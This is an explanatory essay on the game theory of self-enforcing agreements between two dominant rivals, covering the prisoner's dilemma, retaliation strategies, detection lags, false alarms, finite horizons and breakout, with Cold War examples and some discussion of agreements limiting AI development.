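# Cooperation Between Two Dominant Rivals Without a Neutral Verifier

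## Agreements with no outside referee

Two rivals can be so far ahead of everyone else that no outsider can check what they do or punish them for it. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly in that position with nuclear weapons. The United States and China may be approaching it with artificial intelligence, and so may the two leading AI companies. Such rivals can still have something to agree on, such as not building a particular weapon or slowing a race between them. But each would do best if only the other complied, and they have no neutral verifier, an outside party that both trust to determine whether each is complying. They therefore have to sustain any agreement themselves.

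Most study of agreements with no outside referee comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and starts from one small game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Credit for the game usually goes to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). They worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that recruited academics after the Second World War to study military strategy. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can confess or stay silent.

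Two rivals with an agreement each choose between restraint and breach. A breach is any act that breaks the terms, openly or in secret. If only one side breaches, it gets the temptation payoff, T = 5, and the other gets the worst payoff, S = 0. Each side gets R = 3 if both show restraint and P = 1 if both breach.

| Payoff to one side | The other side restrains | The other side breaches |
|---|---|---|
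| It restrains | 3 | 0 |
| It breaches | 5 | 1 |

The payoffs are the conventional ones used in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma* (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), but the argument depends only on their order, T > R > P > S. If the other side shows restraint, breaching yields 5 and restraint yields 3. If the other side breaches, breaching yields 1 and restraint yields 0. Breaching is better either way, so both sides breach and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had shown restraint.

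A side would breach even if it fully trusted the other to show restraint, because it would get 5 instead of 3. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. Promising restraint beforehand doesn't help, since a promise doesn't change the payoffs. Mutual breach is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone.

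With these payoffs, two sides that took turns cheating each other would average 2.5 each (the mean of 5 and 0), less than the 3 each gets from steady restraint. So an agreement to restrain is the best lasting arrangement open to them, if they can find a way to keep it.

### What a court supplies

Suppose a roofer wants a homeowner to pay in advance for a roof of good slate. Once paid, the roofer would profit more by laying a cheap imitation. A homeowner who foresees this will not pay, and the roofer loses a job that both of them wanted done. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later have reason to break it, and both know this. People routinely solve this problem by signing contracts.

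A court solves this problem by doing three jobs. It observes the work, since it can make the roofer hand over invoices and send an expert to inspect the roof. It judges the work by comparing what the expert found with what the contract required. It punishes the roofer by ordering him to pay for a proper roof and, if he doesn't pay, having officers seize his van.

Suppose a court makes any side that breaches pay the other damages of 3. In the table, lone breach then yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint. Lone restraint yields 0 + 3 = 3, more than the 1 from mutual breach, where the two awards cancel out. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the other side does, as it would be with any award above 2. In his Nobel lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) makes the general point that players can reach outcomes like mutual restraint by contract wherever contracts are enforceable,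 but in a single play they practically cannot do so otherwise.

John Locke drew up a similar list in *Second Treatise on Government* (1690), writing that people without a government lack a settled and known law, an impartial judge, and the power to carry out a sentence. Locke seems to have assumed that victims know when someone has injured them. Parties to an arms control agreement cannot assume that they will know of a breach, which is probably why Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, paired the authority to punish with the ability to discern whether punishment is called for. Even a guaranteed punishment cannot enforce a term if breaches of it are undetectable. Arms control specialists therefore distinguish monitoring, which is collecting evidence about what the other side does, from verification, which is judging from that evidence whether the other side is keeping the terms.

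### What makes an agreement self-enforcing

A self-enforcing agreement has no outside body to compel it, and each party keeps it only because breaking it would leave that party worse off. In *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, the economist Telser (1980) states that a party stops keeping the agreement if and only if its gain from stopping now exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing (future gains discounted for the wait). In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) adds that the parties decide for themselves whether a violation has occurred. Nobody assesses damages or rules on whether the breach was an accident, and the injured party's only remedy is to end the agreement once it discovers the violation.

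Under this test, restraint fails in a single play because there is no future cooperation to lose, so a player compares only the 5 from defecting with the 3 from restraint. In repeated dealings, a player who defects also risks losing the gains from future cooperation.

Game theorists usually restate the definition in terms of equilibrium. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) modelled unwritten understandings between a firm and an employee. They followed Aumann in treating self-enforcing agreements as equilibria, and required the stricter kind called perfect equilibrium. This rules out bluffs, because the injured side must still find it worthwhile to punish when the time comes.

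Being an equilibrium may not be enough for an agreement to hold. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness 2000) tested a conjecture of Aumann's about a game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but a risky one. Aumann suspected that an agreement to cooperate in this game would convey nothing about what the players will do, because each would want the other to cooperate whatever it planned to do itself. Other theorists expected talk to work anyway. Whoever is right, the two sides still need some reason to expect each other to keep the deal, even if each would keep it given that expectation.

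A binding contract has a court as its outside referee, so a roofer lays good slate because the customer can sue. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan observe that most states drafting a treaty can choose how far to imitate this kind of enforcement. Two dominant rivals don't have that choice, but the lack of a referee may have some benefit. Scott and Stephan cite some evidence from private contracting that coercive penalties crowd out self-enforcement.

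An agreement adds nothing when two states' interests merely coincide. If both think a weapon useless, neither will build it, whatever the other does. Schelling drew a lesson from a case between this and the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people want to have dinner together but disagree about where. Once they settle on a restaurant, neither wants to go anywhere else, so the agreement holds without any penalty. Schelling suggested that parties with no other means of enforcement might deliberately build some of this incentive into their deals, as when two partners tear a treasure map in half so that each needs the other.

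Deterrence can also work without an agreement. One state may refrain from attacking another because it expects ruinous retaliation, even though neither has promised anything or given anything up. Under an agreement, each side forgoes something it would otherwise do, and the most immediate penalty for a breach is that the other side stops forgoing it. The distinction is not sharp, and Aumann likened the threat that sustains cooperation in repeated games to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that either side could destroy the other even after being struck first. An agreement adds a shared understanding of what counts as a breach, but even written terms may not provide one. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, noted that Washington and Moscow had signed a statement of principles for détente, their easing of tensions in the 1970s, and still disagreed markedly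 about what would violate it.

### Why two dominant rivals are a special case

Ordinary states also live without a world government. Locke thought all independent rulers were in a state of nature towards one another, even when they formed leagues. But a middling power that cheats on a treaty faces something like a referee. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency conducts inspections, and the United Nations Security Council is the last resort when a state cheats. The United States, Russia and China each hold a veto in that council, so each can block enforcement against itself.

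Coalitions also fail as a way to enforce agreements between two dominant rivals. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, argued that treaties with many members had created a foundation for building coalitions against violators, and gave as the clearest example the harsh terms Iraq had to accept after the war over Kuwait. A coalition against one of two dominant powers would consist of the other power and allies who add little to its strength.

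Every verdict on compliance comes from a party with a stake in it, and Locke thought such people too lenient towards themselves and, when injured, too harsh towards others. Onlookers know this and discount accusations, so even a true one may not be believed. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many of its own allies when it accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia.

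Having only two parties makes some things easier. If a forbidden weapon turns up that only two states could have built, each knows which one built it. Oye adds that retaliation between two parties hurts only the cheat, whereas in a group of twenty it also hurts members who complied and may cause a general collapse. Bargaining is simpler too, and he contrasts the Cuban missile crisis, in which two governments had to reach a settlement, with the more complicated crisis among several powers in 1914. A larger group is more likely to include a member that cares little about the future or cannot control its own officials. These advantages help little with a breach that leaves no trace, because the other party must know a breach occurred before it can identify the cheat.

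### Six conditions

For a deal between two such rivals to hold, a good deal has to be true at once.

1. Retaliation must cost a cheat more than the breach gains. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects to come out ahead anyway. In a 1961 article that Roberts quotes, Iklé predicted that responses which merely restore the military situation before the deal would do little to deter. A cheat facing those can reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". This sits awkwardly with Telser's account, in which the injured party can do nothing except end the agreement. The two views fit together if the deal itself is valuable enough, because ending it punishes only a side that will miss it.

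2. No single breach may be decisive. Retaliation happens afterwards, so there has to be an afterwards in which the injured side can still hurt the cheat. The dangerous case is breakout, a breach meant to win a lead before the other side can respond. If the lead is permanent, the penalty never arrives.

3. Each side must see a breach in time. What counts is the detection lag, the time between a breach and the moment the other side can act on it. During a long lag a cheat may collect the temptation payoff several times over. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, gives an example from proposals to limit AI: monitors who discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained the model and copied it have information but no warning.

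4. Being watched must not cost more than the deal is worth. Access that shows compliance also reveals secrets the other side could exploit. In the table, mutual restraint is worth 2 more to each side than mutual breach. If inspections would give away more than that, even a side that fully intends to comply should refuse them.

5. Evidence must be hard to forge. The suspect has reason to lie about what it did, and the accuser may have reason to lie about what it saw. Schelling observed that talk can be cheap when moves are not. A move carries evidence because it costs something or closes off an option, and a record that is to persuade a rival needs some comparable quality.

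6. Neither side may have to go first and stand exposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a homely version, in which Bill owns a blue cap and wants a red one, and Rose owns a red cap and wants a blue one. Both gain from a swap, but whoever hands over a cap first may end up bareheaded. One remedy is to cut the exchange into slices. Oye takes a deal of thirty billion dollars for a billion barrels of oil and breaks it into a series of payments and deliveries, so that neither side ever has much to gain by walking off. Not everything comes in slices, however.

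Meeting one condition can make another harder to meet. For example, closer inspection detects violations sooner but reveals more secrets. Daley expects this kind of tradeoff to be severe for AI.

All six also assume that both sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual breach (R exceeds P for each side). Suppose one rival is so far ahead that it expects to win an unrestrained race, and it values that race at 4 and mutual restraint at 3. It would refuse a deal even with perfect monitoring, because it prefers no deal to one that both sides keep. Daley thinks a bargain over AI is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last. If so, a rival may lose interest in the deal as soon as it becomes confident of winning.

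## Retaliation as the only penalty

Repeated dealings can replace a court's punishment, because a side that cheats this year may lose the other's restraint in every later year. The two sides still have to observe each other's conduct and judge breaches themselves.

Political scientists call the prospect of these later losses the shadow of the future. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives the example of spy satellites. Each power can leave the other's satellites alone because it expects to lose its own if it starts shooting.

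### How patient the two sides must be

Suppose both sides follow grim trigger, a rule under which each side shows restraint until it sees a breach and then breaches forever. Whether this threat deters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a side values the next period relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that the deal will lapse because a government falls or a new technology makes the terms irrelevant. A side that values a guaranteed payoff next year at 95 percent of the same payoff today, and sees a 10 percent chance that the deal will lapse before then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

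With R for mutual restraint, T for lone breach and P for mutual breach, a side that always shows restraint gets

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A side that breaches gets T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A breach gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later period, so it breaks even when the later periods together matter as much as the present one.

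Retaliation here only ends the deal, a penalty Iklé thought too weak to deter cheating. If the injured side could also cut off trade and lower the cheater's payoff to −1, the threshold would fall to 2/6, or about 0.33.

### What a late discovery costs

So far the injured side has responded in the very next period. Suppose instead that k periods pass before it can act. The cheat collects 5 in each of them, and only then do both sides fall to 1. The cheat's total is now T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k·P/(1 − δ), and restraint is at least as good when

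δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is unchanged, but the cheat now compares it with the weight it gives today to a penalty that starts k periods away. The table also includes a lopsided deal, worth only 2 per period to the side that did worse in the negotiations. That side gains 3 from a breach instead of 2, so it needs more patience to comply.

| Periods before retaliation begins | δ needed under equal terms (3 each) | δ needed by a side whose terms are worth 2 |
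|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time. There, the discount rate and the detection lag matter only through their product, so halving the lag helps exactly as much as halving the discount rate. Rivals can do little about each other's patience, but they can often shorten the lag. Better monitoring helps, but the lag also includes the time needed to retaliate. A side that detects a breach at once but takes three years to rebuild a cancelled weapons programme has a lag of three years.

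### Whether the victim will retaliate

Grim trigger passes the usual test of credibility because once each side expects the other to breach forever, breaching is its own best response. But after a breach, both sides get 1 per period when they could get 3 by resuming cooperation. The victim may therefore prefer to forgive, and a cheat that foresees this is not deterred. If the victim retaliates for one period and then forgives, the cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 in the next period, which leaves it better off if it discounts the future at all.

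Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin, and separately Douglas Bernheim and Debraj Ray, turned this objection into a stricter test in 1989. Roughly, an equilibrium is renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where they would all rather switch to another course of play the equilibrium already contains. Grim trigger fails this test because, after a breach, all the players would rather start again from the beginning.

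A punishment can pass this test if the victim gains from it. For example, after a breach, the cheat might have to show restraint for one period while the victim openly does what the deal forbids, after which both return to the deal. The victim gets 5 instead of 3, so it has no reason to waive the penalty. The cheat gets 0 but will accept this if refusing only means facing the same penalty again in the next period. With the standard payoffs, this works for any δ of at least 2/3, compared with at least 0.5 for permanent retaliation.

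The remedy looks harder to use between great powers than it does in theory. It requires a government that has just cheated to refrain from building while its rival builds, and to trust that the rival will stop on schedule. If one period of building would give the rival a lasting lead, no government should accept the remedy.

There is some evidence on whether people think this way from an experiment by Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti, which Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) describe in their survey, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Pairs of subjects chose how much effort to put into a joint project. In one version, a renegotiation-proof equilibrium could support at most a medium level of effort, and subjects rarely chose that level. They did use more forgiving strategies where the theory called for short punishments.

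People seem reluctant to punish. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played repeated dilemmas and chatted with their partner, which in most treatments was the language model GPT-5.2. Participants almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but when the partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The model rarely defected first, so this figure may be based on few cases.

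### False alarms

A side may also retaliate against a rival that did nothing wrong. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels. In their model, firms agree to keep output low so that the price stays high. Each firm sees the market price but not the other firms' output, so it cannot tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to competing for a fixed time before resuming the cartel.

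In Green and Porter's equilibrium, no firm ever cheats and every firm can work out that none has, but they still fight price wars. If they ignored a low price because they knew it came from weak demand, overproducing would become safe and each firm would start to do it. Green and Porter give the example of an industry with weekly price reports, a 2.5 percent chance of a false alarm in any normal week, and ten-week price wars, which would have about one price war a year. These figures are close to those Porter estimated for the American rail freight industry of the 1880s.

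The same arithmetic applies to two rivals with the standard payoffs. Suppose that δ is 0.9, that a breach is always detected after one period, and that in 5 percent of periods the evidence points to a breach although both sides complied. Under permanent retaliation, the deal is worth an average of 2.38 per period to each side instead of 3, because a false alarm eventually ends it. If retaliation lasts two periods before the deal resumes, the average is 2.84, and neither side gains by cheating. One period of retaliation would lose even less to false alarms but is too mild to work, so the best penalty under noisy evidence is the shortest one that deters cheating.

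Relying on retaliation as the only penalty is hard for governments, because a leader would have to retaliate even against a rival that every adviser believes to be innocent. Excusing the rival once would make real cheating attractive later. Even if the leader excused only the cases that looked innocent, the rival would have a reason to disguise its breaches.

Green and Porter's firms all see the same price, but two rival states mostly rely on their own intelligence, so one may start to retaliate while the other has no idea why. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that theorists have found this case much harder and that experiments on it are scarce. In one experiment, by Robert Feinberg and Christopher Snyder, random shocks sometimes gave both players the payoff that a cheated player would get. Subjects cooperated in 68 percent of their choices when the experimenters revealed these shocks afterwards,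 and in 21 percent when they did not. Only 16 people took part, so the exact numbers mean little, but the direction is plausible. Rivals who can show each other their evidence should find it easier to keep a deal than rivals who must hide their sources.

People also become more tolerant when evidence is noisy. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran a version of the game in which each player's choice had a one in eight chance of being reversed. Strategies that were lenient (waiting for a second bad signal before punishing) or forgiving (returning to cooperation after punishing) accounted for 74 percent of play, compared with 47 percent when choices were never reversed.

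### Many possible outcomes

Even with good evidence and credible threats, the threshold for δ only establishes that restraint *can* be an equilibrium. Other outcomes can be too. By the more general folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible set of average payoffs in a credible equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone, which is 1 in the standard game.

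*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) extended the theorem to settings where each side learns of the other's conduct after a random delay. Cooperation is therefore still possible in principle when the delay is uncertain, but it requires more patience.

The theorem is good news for two rivals, but it also allows many outcomes they would not want. Suppose one side breaches openly every fourth period and the other never does. The first averages 3.5 and the second 2.25. Since 2.25 is more than 1, a patient enough victim would put up with this rather than end the relationship. Mutual breach in every period is also an equilibrium for any δ. The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, and the economist Jean Tirole called this multiplicity an embarrassment of riches.

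Much of the evidence on how people behave comes from laboratory experiments. Experimenters can't make a game last forever, so after each round a random draw decides whether there is another. The chance of continuing serves as δ. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers that used variants of the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 subjects and 157,170 choices. In most of these papers, each subject played a series of repeated games against changing partners.

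By their seventh repeated game, 49 percent of subjects opened with cooperation where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14 percent where it could not. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but about half still opened with defection even where cooperation could have lasted. Cooperation became common only where conditions strongly favoured it.

Dal Bó and Fréchette think the reason is doubt about what the partner will do. The condition for δ assumes that each side is sure of the other, so it leaves out S, the payoff to a side that shows restraint while the other breaches. Suppose a side thinks its rival will either follow grim trigger or always breach. With the standard payoffs and a δ of 0.5, restraint is worthwhile only if the side is certain that its rival follows grim trigger. The required probability falls to 50 percent at a δ of 0.6, 20 percent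 at 0.75, and about 6 percent at 0.9. When δ is barely above the threshold, a little suspicion can therefore end the agreement.

Subjects also responded much more to the chance of continuing once they had experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising that chance from about 0.1 to about 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 percent in a subject's first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 percent in the fifteenth. Two dominant rivals play their game once, without practice, so the figures for beginners may be the better guide. But governments have staff who can work out the incentives in advance, whereas most subjects presumably start their first game without having done so.

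Talking may partly substitute for practice. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play seven repeated games with a δ of 0.80 and payoffs for which the threshold is only 0.35. Without communication, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. One chat before each game raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85 percent. Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler had earlier run a similar experiment between humans, in which talking before the game raised cooperation by 53 percentage points and talking during it raised cooperation further. In repeated games, talk seems to help people settle on the cooperative equilibrium, at least when stakes are small and they have no history of hostility. Aumann doubted that talk would convey anything in a risky game played once.

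Language models often cooperate in these games, though it is less clear that the threat of retaliation is the reason. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played the dilemma with the standard payoffs, without knowing when it would end, and cooperated in roughly 89 to 95 percent of choices through round 15. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) varied δ in a repeated trust game. Cooperation came close to its peak at a δ of about 0.925. Beyond that, a longer horizon helped some models and hurt others, although in the simple theory more patience should never make a deal harder to enforce.

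### Longer futures and harder bargaining

Two governments must negotiate which of many possible deals to adopt, and Fearon argues that a long future makes this harder. In his model, two states want to cooperate but prefer different terms. Each can hold out until one of them gives in, but both are worse off while they have no agreement. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the winner's preferred terms.

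A state that holds out for the better deal stands to gain the difference between the two deals in every future period. The more it cares about the future, the more it values that gain and the less it loses by waiting another year to start cooperating, so it bargains harder. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. In the least efficient equilibrium, the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 percent and the average wait is one year. If leaders discounted by 5 percent, his formula would give a 39 percent chance and an average wait of two years.

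This result depends on the states having only two possible deals to choose from. If they could agree on something in between, and each knew how much delay harmed the other, standard bargaining models would predict immediate agreement. Fearon concedes that bargaining theory gives no clear prediction when the states don't know how much delay harms each other.

Two dominant rivals seem especially exposed to this problem because neither can be left out of a deal between them. In talks among many states, a government that holds out risks the others making a deal without it, and Fearon notes that this risk works much like impatience.

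The early Cold War may be an example. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, which should have helped them cooperate, but they kept up a costly arms race. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the race to any deal they could imagine getting. Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out for better terms. The two readings are hard to tell apart from outside, because a state that will never agree and one that is waiting for a better offer both refuse.

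A state that holds out for long also reveals that it can bear the losses from delay. In the 1960s, Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns studied this kind of problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was negotiating with a Soviet Union whose arsenal it could not see. They asked how a player should use private information over a long series of encounters when each use reveals some of it. Their reports founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information.

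### Whether treaties need enforcement at all

Some scholars of actual treaties think the worry about retaliation is misplaced. The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes observed that states mostly keep their agreements, although hardly anybody punishes those that don't. They attributed most violations to ambiguous terms, governments' lack of capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody controls. They recommended consultation, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They distrusted retaliation because it might set off a long series of reprisals over a minor or technical violation.

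Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high, but they argue that states choose which treaties to sign and that most treaties ask for only modest departures from what states would have done anyway. Such treaties need little enforcement because states gain little by breaking them. In the paper's analogy, a school board member counts mistakes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras switched to easier music.

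Downs and colleagues call the size of that departure the depth of cooperation. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and have a δ of 0.95. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side threatens two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

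Chayes and Chayes answered part of this by arguing it was inconceivable that governments would put so much effort into negotiating treaties they did not expect to constrain them. Fearon adds that if poor enforcement were blocking much deeper and better deals, leaders should be visibly unhappy about it and looking for ways to fix it. He finds some sign of this in arms control before reconnaissance satellites, but thinks disagreement over terms was the larger obstacle. In 1963 the superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, where each could easily detect a breach and answer in kind. By the SALT I missile talks, satellites had made monitoring much easier, and the main disputes were over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

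For two dominant rivals, the objection from selection seems the stronger one. A deal in which each side gives up a weapon it would otherwise build is deep by definition, and a good record of compliance with shallow treaties is weak evidence that such a deal would last without retaliation. The methods Chayes and Chayes recommend are still useful alongside retaliation, because a side that asks its rival for an explanation before responding will act on fewer false alarms. In the earlier example with two periods of retaliation, cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise the value of the deal from 2.84 per period to 2.97, almost the full 3.

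## Last rounds and decisive leads

The later losses that deter cheating can disappear if both sides know when their dealings will end, or if one side's breach is so successful that the other can never retaliate.

### A known last round

Suppose two rivals with the standard payoffs play exactly ten rounds, and both know it. In round 10, neither can be punished later, so both breach, as they would in a single play. In round 9, each knows that the other will breach in round 10 whatever happens now, so restraint gains nothing and both breach again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to each earlier round back to round 1. Each side ends with 10 points, although ten rounds of mutual restraint would have given it 30.

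The argument works just as well for a thousand rounds, but it requires the number of rounds to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible.

Backward induction also requires the last round to have only one equilibrium. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that cooperation can survive a known end in games that have several. For example, the dilemma could include a third option, breaking off all relations. If both sides break off, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −3. Breaking off is then the best reply to breaking off, just as breach is the best reply to breach. In a game of two rounds, the sides can agree to show restraint in round 1 and breach in round 2, but to break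 off relations in round 2 if anyone cheated in round 1. Restraint earns 3 + 1 = 4 and cheating earns 5 − 2 = 3, so neither side gains by cheating in round 1. As with grim trigger, though, both sides would rather forgive a breach than carry out the threat.

### Doubt about what the rival will do

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) proved in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that even in the ordinary dilemma, a little doubt about the other side can hold off the unravelling. In their main model, one side, B, thinks its rival, A, is probably calculating but might just follow tit for tat, opening with restraint and then copying the other side's last move.

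If A breaches when tit for tat would call for restraint, B learns that A is calculating. Both sides then breach until the end, by backward induction, so A has a reputation to lose. B can show restraint until A breaches and then breach for good. This risks one bad round for a chance of many good ones, which is worthwhile if enough rounds remain. A can then earn nearly as much by imitating tit for tat. The more rounds are left, the more A would lose by breaching, while the gain from a breach stays the same.

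With the standard payoffs and a 10 percent chance that A follows tit for tat, their formula guarantees that A will imitate it as long as more than 62 rounds remain. At 1 percent, the threshold is 602 rounds. Kreps and colleagues call their bounds loose, so cooperation may well last longer. The threshold does not depend on the length of the game, so the final rounds, where cooperation may break down, are a small part of a long enough game.

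Doubt about what B knows can be enough. Even if B knows that A is calculating, A keeps up the pretence as long as it isn't sure that B knows, and B gains by acting as if it were fooled. If the only doubt is about whether a rival might prefer mutual restraint to exploiting the other side, however, both sides have to be in doubt. Once it is common knowledge that one of them has no such preference, both breach in every round.

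### How people play when they know the end

Andreoni and Miller tested this model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*). Later experiments gave seemingly conflicting results on whether people learn to cooperate or to defect with experience. To settle this, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 subjects and ran a new one with students at New York University (*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017).

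In the new experiment, students played 20 or 30 games, each against a randomly chosen partner and each lasting a known four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 51 points and mutual defection 39. In the harsh version, a lone defector got 87 and the victim 5; in the mild version, they got 63 and 22. The second column of the table, calculated from their formula, shows how sure a player must be that the partner follows grim trigger before cooperating at the start beats always defecting.

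| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperation in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperation in last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh, 4 rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Harsh, 8 rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
| Mild, 4 rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Mild, 8 rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round, which is nearly right for the last round and badly wrong for the first. In the two middle rows, players need the same confidence in each other to cooperate, but one game is twice as long as the other. Their rates of first-round cooperation did not differ significantly. Longer games therefore seem to encourage cooperation because it is worth more in them, not because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

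Students increasingly learned to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. In the mild eight-round game, the most common breaking point came about one round earlier for every ten games played. This is backward induction, but very slow. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated further play. In the simulations, first-round cooperation in the mild eight-round game was still above 80 percent after 1,000 games, while in the other three games it soon fell below 10 percent.

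If two rivals know when their deal ends, their cooperation will therefore probably break down only near the end, at least when they have no practice with the final rounds. They should still prefer a deal that runs until one of them leaves over one that expires on a set date. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, cite an earlier experiment by Dal Bó in which people cooperated more when the length of the game was random than when it was fixed, even though the expected length was the same.

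In all these experiments the last round was worth no more than any other. Two rivals developing a powerful technology may face a final round worth more than all the earlier ones together, and one of them may be able to choose when that round happens.

### A breach that wins outright

The condition for restraint in repeated games assumes that a cheat always faces retaliation in the end. Breakout may avoid it. Let a breakout succeed with probability q, after which the cheat gets W in every later period. If it fails, both sides fall to P for good. The cheat still gets T in the first period, so restraint is at least as good when

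R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δ[qW + (1 − q)P].

For a very patient side, δ is close to 1 and the first term on the right disappears. What remains is R ≥ qW + (1 − q)P, which rearranges to

q ≤ (R − P)/(W − P).

With R = 3, P = 1 and W = 9, the limit is 2/8, or 0.25. A less patient side is easier to tempt. At a δ of 0.9 the deal holds only if q is at most 0.22, and at 0.75 only if q is at most 0.17. At 0.5, any chance of success breaks the deal. More patience cannot raise the limit above 0.25, because it adds as much weight to the winnings after a successful breakout as to the losses after a failed one.

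The limit falls quickly as the prize W grows. If W is 21, a 10 percent chance of success is enough to break the deal, and if W is 101, 2 percent is enough. Harsher penalties for failure raise the limit. If a failed breakout left the cheat at −1 instead of 1, the limit for W = 9 would be 0.4.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes the extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Meeting every day for years does not help them cooperate, because whoever wrongly trusts the other is killed and cannot retaliate.

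### Promises that a shift in power undoes

Fearon applied the same idea to states with an advantage in striking first. Suppose two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 1, and a war would do each of them 0.1 worth of damage. A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.4 if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 0.6, and B will attack unless A gets at most 0.5. No division satisfies both, although both would prefer an even split to a war they start at the same moment. Fearon doubted that this alone often causes wars. He found no European leader who reasoned that one side would attack however they settled their disputes, even in July 1914, when leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first. He thought it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer workable deals, making other problems more likely to end in war.

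He thought slower changes in power mattered more. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of the Russian army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to pursue a more aggressive policy there, and Austria would have had to accept it. Everyone could see this, so the promise was not worth making. A declining state in this position fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. This is the commitment problem again, and it arises even if both states know each other's strength and motives perfectly.

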